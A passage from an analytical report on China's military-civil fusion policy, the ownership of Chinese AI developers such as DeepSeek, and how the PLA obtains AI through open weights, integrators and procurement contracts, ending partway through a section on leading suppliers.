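# Military-civil fusion and the PLA's access to private Chinese frontier AI

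## What military-civil fusion is and what military access to AI can mean

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defense economies so that each can draw on the other's technology, people and money. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, stands to gain from it. Beyond computing, the policy covers infrastructure, weapons procurement, logistics, personnel training and wartime mobilization. AI has become an important part of it because commercial companies and universities, rather than arms makers, have done much of the work on China's strongest models. In an annual report to Congress quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon credited the country's "commercial and academic AI sectors" with its progress on language models in 2024.

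### From Deng to Xi

The idea of military-civil fusion is older than the term. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a strategy of civil-military integration (军民结合), which encouraged the state-owned companies that supplied the military to make civilian and dual-use goods as well. Deng hoped to help the civilian economy and make the defense sector more efficient (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*). The initial priority was to rebuild the civilian economy, which Mao's policies had devastated, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

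Hu Jintao introduced the word "fusion" in 2007, when he told the Party Congress that China should take "a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". At least on paper, this meant closer coordination than the earlier term, "integration". CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* interprets integration as combining two sectors that otherwise ran separately, and fusion as coordinating them throughout. The new term appeared four times in the five-year plan for 2011–2015 and ten times in the next one.

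Xi Jinping then made fusion a national strategy, apparently in March 2015. That date comes from *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 essay from The Diplomat reprinted by QOSHE. In January 2017 the Politburo announced a central commission to run the policy, with Xi as chairman, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese President Xi Jinping to head new commission*. The provinces set up their own commissions. At the central commission's first full meeting that June, Xi called for lower "access thresholds" and for policies that bring more capable companies, skilled people, technology and capital into defense work, according to the official English summary, China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017). The summary lists oceans, outer space, cyberspace, biology and new energy as fields that can serve both military and civilian needs, but it does not list AI.

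The emphasis of Chinese policy reversed between Deng and Xi. Deng wanted defense companies to support the civilian economy, while Xi wants the civilian economy to strengthen the military, though he also promised in the 2017 speech that growth would benefit. Tang points out in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that Chinese policy still treats the exchange as two-way, using "spin-on" (民参军) for civilian technology that enters the military and "spin-off" (军转民) for military technology that enters civilian use.

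Spin-on has been slow. The PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned in 2019 that adoption was sluggish or even stalling in some regions, and Tang writes that civilian firms often remain outside the defense supply chain. In its March 2026 five-year plan, the government promised better "green channels" (expedited routes) for civilian technology into the PLA. Tang sees the need for these exceptions as a hint that the ordinary routes still work badly.

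### Why the term has faded

Chinese leaders have almost stopped using the phrase "military-civil fusion", though foreign analysts still use it constantly. Xi seems to have last said it in public in 2019. The premier's annual report to the legislature had included it since 2014 but left it out in 2020. Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* noted the omission at the time. The five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 do not contain the phrase either.

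The most likely reason is American attention. Vice President Mike Pence attacked the policy in October 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did so in January 2020. Both described it as a legal duty on Chinese companies to share technology with the military. During 2020 the Trump administration cited the policy when it barred certain Chinese students and researchers from the United States and restricted investment in companies that supply the PLA. Cheung (2023) writes in *National Strategic Integration* that the Chinese authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism mounted. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear but find that the goals for the defense sector have stayed the same.

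The case for concealment is still strong because much of the apparatus stayed in place. A Diplomat essay reprinted by QOSHE gives several examples. The Party charter still includes fusion among the strategies the Party pledges to carry out. Shandong's fusion commission had a working office in 2025. Guangdong left the term out of the body of its 2021 plan, but an appendix mentioned a separate provincial plan for "deep development" of fusion that was never made public. A joint laboratory of the PLA Navy's submarine academy and a civilian marine institute in Qingdao dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its research.

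Officials now prefer the phrase "integrated national strategic system" (一体化国家战略体系), which is not entirely new. Xi used it in the June 2017 speech to describe what fusion should build. Cheung searched major Chinese media and the defense ministry's website and found an average of fewer than 20 mentions a year from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had raised the idea with military delegates to the legislature. Cheung regards it as a broader successor to fusion that also covers strategic reserves, the resilience of the defense industry and preparation for a major war, while The Diplomat's essayist thinks the old policy continues out of public view. The disagreement makes little difference to AI companies. The same central commission oversees the work under either name, and the 2026 plan, in Euclera's English translation, commits the government to "improve the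 channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side.

### The developers and who owns them

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's name for fighting in which AI and other emerging technologies analyze masses of data, speed up commanders' decisions and make strikes more precise. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes it as the stage after mechanization (machinery) and informatization (networks and data). The Chinese government's 2019 defense white paper placed it "on the horizon" (quoted by NIDS, Japan's defense research institute, 2022). *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes "intelligentization" as one of Xi's top priorities.

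China's defense conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology this requires, which Probasco and colleagues see as the reason the PLA increasingly looks to commercial suppliers. For frontier AI, those suppliers would be the developers that train their own large models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Baidu are large publicly traded technology groups. Zhipu and MiniMax are younger companies that are also publicly traded. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, began as a venture-backed startup.

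DeepSeek has the most unusual ownership of the group. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang led the company's first funding round in mid-2026 and kept control. Every investor except the national AI fund, a state investment vehicle, had to put its money into an entity that Liang held, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless the company listed sooner.

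Those terms became public in October 2026, when The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* first reported the details of a second round and Chinese outlets relayed them. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. State investors supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They included the telephone carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the financial firms CICC and CITIC Securities. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) examined company registration records in November and confirmed that both carriers took part.

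The 27 percent is the state investors' share of the funding round, not of DeepSeek. The company's valuation was 615.5 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), so their investment of about 28 billion yuan would buy between 4 and 5 percent of it, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. DeepSeek itself had published no details of the round by 20 November.

"Private" is a loose word for any of these companies. McFaul and colleagues warn that Chinese corporate structures are notoriously opaque, and that many firms that report no state ownership almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state. The safest reading of "private" is that the state has no majority stake that outsiders can see.

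### Open weights, local deployment and integrators

A trained language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it see which account is sending requests and close that account. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of their models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement.

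After someone downloads a model, its developer does not learn who is running it or what for. The developer cannot take the copy back or stop the user from training it further on their own documents. A license can forbid particular uses, but a user on a closed network can ignore it without anyone outside knowing.

Downloading a model also gives the user only the weights as they were on the day of release. Theüser usually does not get the training data, and does not get the people who know how to build the next version. A developer can also choose not to release its best model.

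Local deployment means running a model on the user's own machines. Militaries have reason to want this because a unit on a network with no internet connection cannot send questions to a company's server. The hardware can be expensive. During the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, the price in China of one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, according to 智东西. Smaller models run on much cheaper equipment but are somewhat less capable.

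Many offices lack both the machines to run a model and the staff to set one up, so they turn to an integrator, which supplies the hardware, installs someone else's model, connects it to the customer's files, adapts it to the job and keeps it running. If the model is open-weight, the integrator needs no contract with the developer, who may never learn of the sale.

For a comparison from another industry, the robot maker Unitree stated in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications to its machines. A writer for War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, largely accepted this and argued that the Communist Party had brought the military to Unitree through channels that required "no corporate consent". However, Unitree acknowledged in March 2026 that it had received funding from sources with military connections,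 according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that argues for tighter restrictions on such companies. A robot maker has some say over who gets its machines because it has to sell each one once, but the publisher of an open-weight model has less because the model can be copied for free.

### Five levels of access

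A claim that the PLA "has access" to a company's AI can mean anything from downloading a model for free to controlling the company's research. Access can be divided into five levels, ordered by how much the military gets from the developer beyond what is available to the public.

1. Using published weights. Technicians at a military hospital download a DeepSeek model and run it on the hospital's own servers.
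2. Buying through an integrator. A regional headquarters pays a computer company for servers that arrive with Qwen installed and connected to the headquarters' maintenance records.
3. Contracting with the developer. A PLA research institute signs an agreement with the company that trained the model, and the company's engineers adapt it to the institute's work.
4. Reaching unreleased models and staff. A developer lets a military laboratory use a model that it has not released to anyone else, and lends the laboratory some of the researchers who built it.
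5. Directing the developer's research, computing power and choice of customers. A military body instructs the company to spend its chips on a model for planning air operations and to stop serving foreign clients.

These examples are illustrations, but the hospital one resembles a real case. FDD reports that the Chinese military runs DeepSeek within its hospital network. Whether that counts as level 1 or level 2 depends on who installed it.

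With an open-weight model, the first two levels require only that the developer has published the model. From level 3 upward, the developer has to take part, willingly or under pressure, and at level 5 it no longer chooses its own work. The evidence for a claim therefore has to match the level of access claimed. A PLA purchasing document that names DeepSeek shows that some unit wants the model, but not whether anyone at DeepSeek knows. A single organization can also have access at several levels at once, for example by using a free model for paperwork and contracting for something more demanding.

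### What counts as nationalization

Nationalization here means the formal transfer of a developer's ownership to the state, whether the state buys the company or takes it by decree. The state can also gain influence over a company in several other ways, all of which leave its ownership mostly unchanged.

State investment is the simplest arrangement. A government fund or state-owned company buys some of the shares, as China Mobile did at DeepSeek, and becomes one owner among many. Its influence depends on the terms of the investment as well as the size of its stake. In DeepSeek's first round, the national AI fund put in only 1 billion yuan, a tenth of Tencent's contribution, but it was the only outside investor that kept its voting rights.

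A special management share, often called a "golden share" in English, is a very small state stake in a company, typically about 1 percent, that carries disproportionate rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance's founders and investors still owned the rest.

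A company can have a Party committee even if neither the Party nor the state owns any of its shares. The Party charter requires a Party organization in any enterprise with at least three full Party members, so most sizable Chinese companies have one, including private ones. The charter gives these organizations a part in deciding major questions at state-owned companies, but a weaker role at private ones, where they guide the company to obey the law and follow Party policy. A private company's committee may have more influence than the charter suggests if its secretary is also a senior executive.

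State ownership would not by itself make a developer part of the military, either. China Mobile, for example, is state-owned and sells telephone service to the public. Many state-owned companies report to a civilian commission that manages the government's holdings, and the PLA has to deal with them as a customer.

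## Three views on whether access makes nationalization unnecessary

If the PLA would still be a customer of a state-owned developer, it is unclear what Beijing would gain by owning one. Some writers think the Party and the PLA can already get what they need from private labs, which would make a takeover pointless or even harmful. Others expect this to change as AI becomes more powerful, because buying a model is a poor substitute for controlling the lab that makes it. A third group doubts that the PLA has much special access.

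Hardly anyone defends one of these positions in full. Most relevant authors wrote to advise Washington on chips, blacklists or the use of Chinese models, and they commit to only part of an argument about nationalization.

### Access suffices

In full, the argument that Beijing has no need to nationalize goes like this:

1. Private labs, rather than the government, build China's most capable models.
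2. The PLA can obtain those models by downloading published weights or buying from suppliers.
3. If a company holds something back, the Party can compel it to cooperate.
4. State ownership would slow the labs down.

Conclusion: nationalization would give Beijing little that it cannot already get, and would put the labs' progress at risk.

The best support for the claims about who builds the models and how the PLA gets them comes from an April 2026 paper by McFaul and Bresnick, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of PLA purchasing documents. They write that "to our knowledge" commercial labs, not the government, are developing China's best models. The qualification is appropriate because a secret government model would be unlikely to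 appear in public documents. They find that the PLA benefits by signing contracts with nontraditional vendors (suppliers that do not report state ownership) and by adopting open models such as DeepSeek's.

McFaul and Bresnick's argument is about American chips. Their reasoning is that if the PLA uses the commercial labs' models, slowing those labs will slow the PLA too. This requires only that the PLA get something useful from the labs, not everything it wants. They also warn that public purchasing documents cannot support comprehensive claims about how far the military has adopted AI. They do not discuss who should own the labs and reach no conclusion about nationalization.

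The claim that Beijing controls the developers is bolder. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, whose foreword states without qualification that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The two chairmen point out that the leading developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. This support gives the state leverage, but it does not show that any developer has obeyed an order against its own interests. The committees were investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models, and the chairmen do not claim that control leaves Beijing with no reason to own the developers.

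Two other cases show compulsion more clearly. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) recalls that Beijing cancelled Ant Group's $37 billion stock market listing after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulators, and then fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. In April 2026 regulators ordered the unwinding of Meta's completed $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, the first time Beijing had used its security review of foreign investment in this way. In both cases the state stopped a company from doing something. Getting a lab's researchers to do excellent work for the military is harder, and neither case shows that the Party can do it.

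The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes the fullest case that nationalization is unnecessary. It argues that Beijing has "less need to jump directly to formal seizure" because it has so many other tools, including Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The essay calls this "state steering". It also warns that labs depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment, so a nationalized lab that lost its best people and answered to a bureaucracy could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

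The evidence that nationalization would drive researchers away is indirect. Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private companies, which suggests that officials worry about losing researchers. We can't tell from the documents how many would leave.

The Cairo Review essay is fairly confident about the present but does not rule out nationalization later. It lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

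- A lab becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over computing power, for instance because labs train their models offshore.

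Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and controls on computing power. It would turn to formal nationalization only if those measures failed, or if one company became both central and unmanageable.

Two developments in 2026 fit this account. One was the national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek, which gave the state some influence over the company while leaving its founder in control. In June, The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) compared the investment talks to reported discussions between the Trump administration and OpenAI about a government stake, so this kind of arrangement is not unique to China. The other development was a Chinese proposal in October for new export controls on AI. According to The Straits Times' opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*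 (2026), Beijing was making clear that it could cut off foreign users, though it was not doing so. If regulators can order a model kept inside the country, Beijing has one less reason to buy the company that made it.

But the Cairo Review essay is about the Party's power over the labs, and says much less about what the PLA gets from them. It states that there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. Someone could accept everything it says about the Party steering the labs and still think the PLA's access is limited.

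### Access falls short

The opposing argument is mainly about a future technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that performs as well as humans on a wide variety of tasks.

1. AGI would be a decisive source of national power, and Chinese leaders will treat it as one once it looks close.
2. A government that believed this would want to keep its best model secret, pool computing power in one project and decide alone who may use the result.
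3. Procurement cannot provide any of this, because a customer gets only what a lab is willing to sell, and rival labs keep their own chips and ideas.

Conclusion: however good the PLA's access is today, Beijing will have to take over the leading labs as AGI approaches.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. In it, a fictional Chinese company called DeepCent stands in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind the best American lab. China's leader, who has long been suspicious of software companies, changes his mind and "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research".

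It begins with a system for sharing information between companies. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. By the end of 2026 the companies are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centers. The government also builds an enormous data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing that the researchers will eventually move into. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there, and the collective uses almost half of the country's AI computing power.

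In a summary by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, the new data center has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as a single top American lab. If China has 12 percent in total, it has enough for one lab of that size but not two, so no Chinese lab can match the Americans while several competitors divide the chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough computing power in at least one lab. A PLA contract with DeepSeek would not move Alibaba's chips into DeepSeek's data center.

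*AI 2027* uses "nationalization" loosely, without requiring a formal transfer of ownership. The state merges the labs' people, ideas and chips, but some companies keep part of their computing power for other work, and the scenario leaves unspecified who ends up with the shares. This merger is the deepest of the five levels of access, and it could in principle happen while private investors remained the legal owners.

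So far, the events the scenario predicted for China have not happened on its dates. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the leading labs had merged or pooled their chips. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traced shareholdings in August, found that DeepSeek's founder held 81.6 percent of its Chinese operating company. Government bodies held 18.1 percent of Moonshot's, a substantial stake but far from a takeover. State investors put more money into DeepSeek that autumn but bought only a small stake.

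The labs were also competing with each other, whereas in the scenario they share as a collective. In June, Lin described them as cutting prices to ruinous levels and poaching each other's researchers, while more than 30 provincial governments backed rival champions.

*AI 2027* was more accurate about the gap between the two countries, at least in hacking. The House committee chairmen report that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu was therefore about as far behind as DeepCent is in the story, but it stayed a separate company and published its weights for anyone to download.

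Defenders of the scenario can reply that its dates were too early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had reached about 65 percent of the expected pace. It did not grade the predictions about China. Slowing the whole scenario to 65 percent of its original pace would move the start of nationalization from mid-2026 to early 2027. This adjustment is rough, since progress in 2026 may not have kept to the 2025 pace and Chinese politics need not follow AI benchmarks. Kokotajlo and colleagues also claimed little certainty, calling much of the scenario "guesswork".

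Some more recent writers take the idea seriously without adopting that timetable. In July 2026 the staff of a newsletter about Chinese technology discussed how Beijing would react once a Chinese lab matched Mythos. In the most restrictive scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the government demands to see every new model first. It keeps the full version of Zhipu's model for official use, including defense, and lets the public have a weakened one. Other labs sign over computing power to Zhipu, and researchers who work on government projects have to surrender their passports. The staff gave these probabilities:

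| ChinaTalk staff member | Open release with little intervention | Government and key companies first, others later | Kept inside labs and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Irene Zhang thinks secrecy is most likely, noting that China kept the early years of its nuclear weapons and satellite program highly classified and, under Mao, built secret cities to hide defense factories. Zhang thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory, and outsiders have no reliable estimate of how much AI computing power China has. If that is right, the lack of any visible merger by December 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers would be harder to hide, because China has a limited number of star researchers and many of them know each other and have lived abroad. Zhang therefore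 imagines the state partly absorbing an existing lab instead of building a secret one from scratch.

Zhang's colleagues are more skeptical. Jordan thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state for breakthroughs, and expects tighter regulation, golden shares and minority investments. Lily also argues that private companies have produced such good models that the Party may doubt it could do better. Aqib gave more weight to open release after Moonshot published its powerful Kimi K3 model that month, apparently without close scrutiny.

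Even in the secretive scenario, Zhipu looks like a normal company from the outside and keeps selling ordinary AI products. Jordan calls this outcome nationalization, though nobody buys out the shareholders. *AI 2027* and ChinaTalk both support the idea that a worried government would want exclusive control, but neither gives much reason to think it would need legal ownership to get it.

Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese leaders care enough about AGI to do any of this. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. By contrast, Kyle Chan told Congress in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers, and the industry as a whole, are more interested in several other races, such as making models more efficient. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026),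 by Jacob Stokes, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Chinese leaders may believe in AGI strongly enough to justify seizing the labs, but current evidence does not establish that they do.

### Fusion is overstated

Both arguments so far take for granted that the PLA has meaningful access to the private labs. Skeptics of military-civil fusion question that:

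1. Few private technology companies do defense work, and most of those that do have minor roles.
2. Decades of policy have changed this only slowly, because the state can force a company to hand over a technology but cannot force companies and the military to work well together.
3. The PLA therefore gets the labs' models mostly as any member of the public would, by downloading them.

The PLA does not have deep enough access to the labs to replace nationalization, so Beijing must have other reasons for leaving them in private hands.

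The first two premises go back to Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's 2021 CNAS paper, *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. Kania and Laskai found no law that made participation in fusion compulsory, although Pence and Pompeo had described a legal duty to take part. They also saw the intense attention from China's leaders as a sign that the policy was struggling, since Xi would not have needed a commission to push the civilian and defense economies together if they had already fused.

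They report that only about 2 percent of China's private high-tech companies did defense work as of 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles. Chinese scholars had put the share below 1 percent in 2010. State-owned arms makers still dominated the market, licenses were hard to get, and the rules barred companies with foreign investors from the licenses they would need to participate fully. More than 35 investment funds had set out to raise over $68.5 billion for fusion since 2015, but some apparently did not spend all their money, or claimed to have raised more than they had.

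Kania and Laskai also give examples of companies resisting the state. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it was initially reluctant, then handed over paper printouts, which were much less useful than digital files. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring program. Civilian agencies made these requests, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how a company would respond to the PLA.

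The paper is more moderate than its title suggests. It concedes that the party-state can get a particular technology out of a company "in extremis", with or without a law. But it denies that forced transfers are routine, or that they could support a system of military innovation that needs thousands of suppliers to cooperate. In a summary for Defense One (2021), Kania and Laskai called concerns about fusion "legitimate" and wrote that Chinese companies had secretly passed sensitive foreign technology to the military on several occasions. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, published by Marine Corps University, gives the policy more credit, holding that it has accelerated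 the PLA's modernization.

The 2 percent figure is also less relevant to frontier AI than it might seem. WireScreen counts only five companies at the front of China's AI industry. If one of them worked closely with the PLA, the national percentage would hardly move, but the military would have access to one of the country's best labs. The figure also predates the open-weight language models that the PLA can now download. Kania and Laskai partly anticipated this issue, noting that the open AI platforms of Baidu, Alibaba and others could be available to military users, just as American ones were.

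Among newer writers, Lin is the closest to this view. Lin thinks market competition drives Chinese AI as much as the state does, and writes that fusion "touches some companies deeply and others barely at all". Lin would tell these companies apart by how much of their revenue comes from government contracts, whether key staff have government or military ties, and whether they offer the state something it cannot get elsewhere. These criteria are more useful than a national percentage. However, Lin also thinks Beijing eventually pulls the most successful companies toward itself. The Cairo Review essay goes further toward the skeptics, stating that the labs are not known to be deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. The House committees' report, published five months later, includes an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

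After the Pentagon put Alibaba on a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, Alibaba said it was not part of "any military-civil fusion strategy" and announced a lawsuit, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). Baidu and the carmaker BYD also rejected their listings. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies. That accusation concerns American policy and is little evidence of what the PLA does with AI.

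Alibaba has American business to protect, so its denial is weak evidence by itself. But the weights of its Qwen models are free to download, so the denial could be true even if many PLA units use them.

### The facts in dispute

- Do private companies win a large share of the PLA's AI contracts, including important ones, or mostly minor work?
- Does the PLA rely on Chinese language models for operations, or mainly use them for experiments and office tasks?
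- Do the developers themselves help the military, or does the PLA get their models only through downloads and integrators?
- Do enough researchers move between military-linked universities and private labs to carry over know-how that published weights do not contain?
- Will developers risk their foreign customers, investors and supply of chips for the sake of military work?
- Can the PLA use existing law to demand unreleased models, staff and computing power, and would it get useful cooperation if it did?
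- Do Chinese leaders think AGI is important enough to justify secrecy and a single national project?
- Would ownership give the state any control that it could not get through regulation, contracts and minority stakes, and how much talent and speed would the labs lose?

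## How the PLA buys AI from private firms

When a PLA unit wants an AI system and sees no need for secrecy, it usually advertises the purchase on a military procurement website and later posts the winner's name. Researchers have collected thousands of these postings, which are the best public evidence of which companies sell AI to the military. Private firms win many of the contracts, but mostly small ones. The best-known private suppliers are not the companies that build China's strongest models.

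### From tender to award

A PLA unit may first announce what it intends to buy, which gives companies time to prepare. It then issues a tender or, for some purchases, asks for price quotations. Companies submit bids, and evaluators score them. The unit then posts an award notice that names the winner and up to three of the bidders, and usually gives the price. If only one supplier is suitable, the unit can skip the competition and post a sole-source notice.

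A July 2025 software project at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology illustrates the terms. The university wanted upgrades to its graduate admissions and training system, its cloud platform and the way it moves data between separate networks. The software had to run on Chinese hardware and operating software. The winning bidder would see the detailed coding standards only after signing a secrecy agreement. The university would own all the source code and other intellectual property, and could change some requirements partway through.

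This was not an AI contract, and other units may ask for less. But such terms suit a contractor paid to write custom software better than a lab that wants to sell the same model to thousands of customers. An integrator that installs someone else's open-weight model also has less to lose by accepting them.

Classified work goes through a closed channel. The PLA invites selected companies to bid, or negotiates with just one, and does not publish the documents. A private company may need three approvals to do this kind of work:

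- A secrecy qualification (保密资格) allows it to handle classified information up to a set level.
- A research and production license (武器装备科研生产许可) covers the weapons and components in an official catalog.
- Registration as an equipment supplier (装备承制单位资格) lets it contract directly with the PLA's equipment buyers.

Kania and Laskai described licensing limits on foreign investors. These limits would be awkward for Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, though such a company might be able to set up a separate affiliate with only Chinese owners.

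According to McFaul and colleagues, a supplier that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only and sole-source contracts, which may be more profitable than civilian sales. Their source is a post on the Chinese web platform Sohu, so the claim is better evidence of what companies hope for than of what they get.

### Who wins the contracts

The most detailed study of the winners is by McFaul and colleagues (CSET, September 2025). It covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, to their knowledge the largest collection in any public study.

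The researchers searched military procurement documents for a long list of Chinese keywords, from "neural network" to "swarm", and then sorted the results in two ways. They checked the project titles against other lists of words that suggested a purchase was or was not related to AI, and they had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, compare each notice with a written definition. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. The same model extracted the winners, bids and prices, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand.

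Their definition of "AI-related" is broad. It includes AI software, data collection, and any hardware that may incorporate or enable AI, such as autonomous vehicles and specialized chips. The title keywords include general words such as "software", "data" and "server". But the definition excludes medical systems, so the military hospitals that run DeepSeek would probably not show up. The data also end a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous in January 2025, so they don't cover any later changes in the PLA's purchases.

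In all, 3,789 organizations bid for at least one of these contracts and 1,560 won one. McFaul and colleagues looked up the ownership only of the 338 that won at least two, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They sorted these organizations by what each one reports about itself:

| | State-owned firms | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
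| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total disclosed value | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average disclosed value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Contracts without a published value | 21% | 36% | 22% |

(The number of contracts for state-owned firms is an estimate based on the other figures in their column.)

Nontraditional vendors won almost half of this group's contracts but only 26 percent of the disclosed money. State-owned firms' average contract was more than four times as large. If the contracts without a published value were worth as much as the others in their category, the private share would still be about 26 percent. However, units may have withheld some prices because the projects were unusually large or sensitive.

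The 1,222 organizations that won only one contract are a bigger source of uncertainty. They received about $148 million of the $535.5 million in disclosed spending. If all of them were private, private firms would have received 47 percent of the total, and if none were, 19 percent. I would guess the share is nearer the top of that range, because three-quarters of the organizations that won between two and nine contracts were nontraditional vendors.

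These contracts are small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The average contract with a private firm is worth about $170,000, which can pay for adapting and installing AI but not for training a frontier model.

The PLA's AI purchases were growing. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. (The study's text gives 16 percent, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) The disclosed value of these awards rose by 12.5 percent. A full-year comparison is impossible because some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing.

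The public notices also leave out classified contracts, and nobody outside the system knows how large those are. Counting them would probably lower the private share of spending, since state-owned firms have the licenses and still dominate major weapons. But if successful private suppliers move on to classified contracts, the notices also leave out some of those suppliers' most important work.

*Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese organizations, offers a partial check. Datenna searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records dating back to 2020 and flagged 1,617 tenders that used two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligent". Research institutions did well in these tenders too. Xi'an Jiaotong University won 82 of 114 bids related to "intelligent combat", and an atmospheric physics institute of the Chinese Academy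 of Sciences won 12 of 19 related to gathering information.

Both datasets show that universities and state institutes are major suppliers, but they differ on which ones rank highest. In their discussion of leading universities, McFaul and colleagues count 33 contracts for Northwestern Polytechnical University and 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but do not mention Xi'an Jiaotong University. The datasets cover different periods and use different search terms, so either ranking could be accurate for the contracts it covers. Any one organization's position is therefore weak evidence of its importance as a supplier.

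### The leading private suppliers

Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most contracts in the CSET data were state-owned firms or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the Seven Sons of National Defence, universities with deep ties to the arms industry, together won 114.

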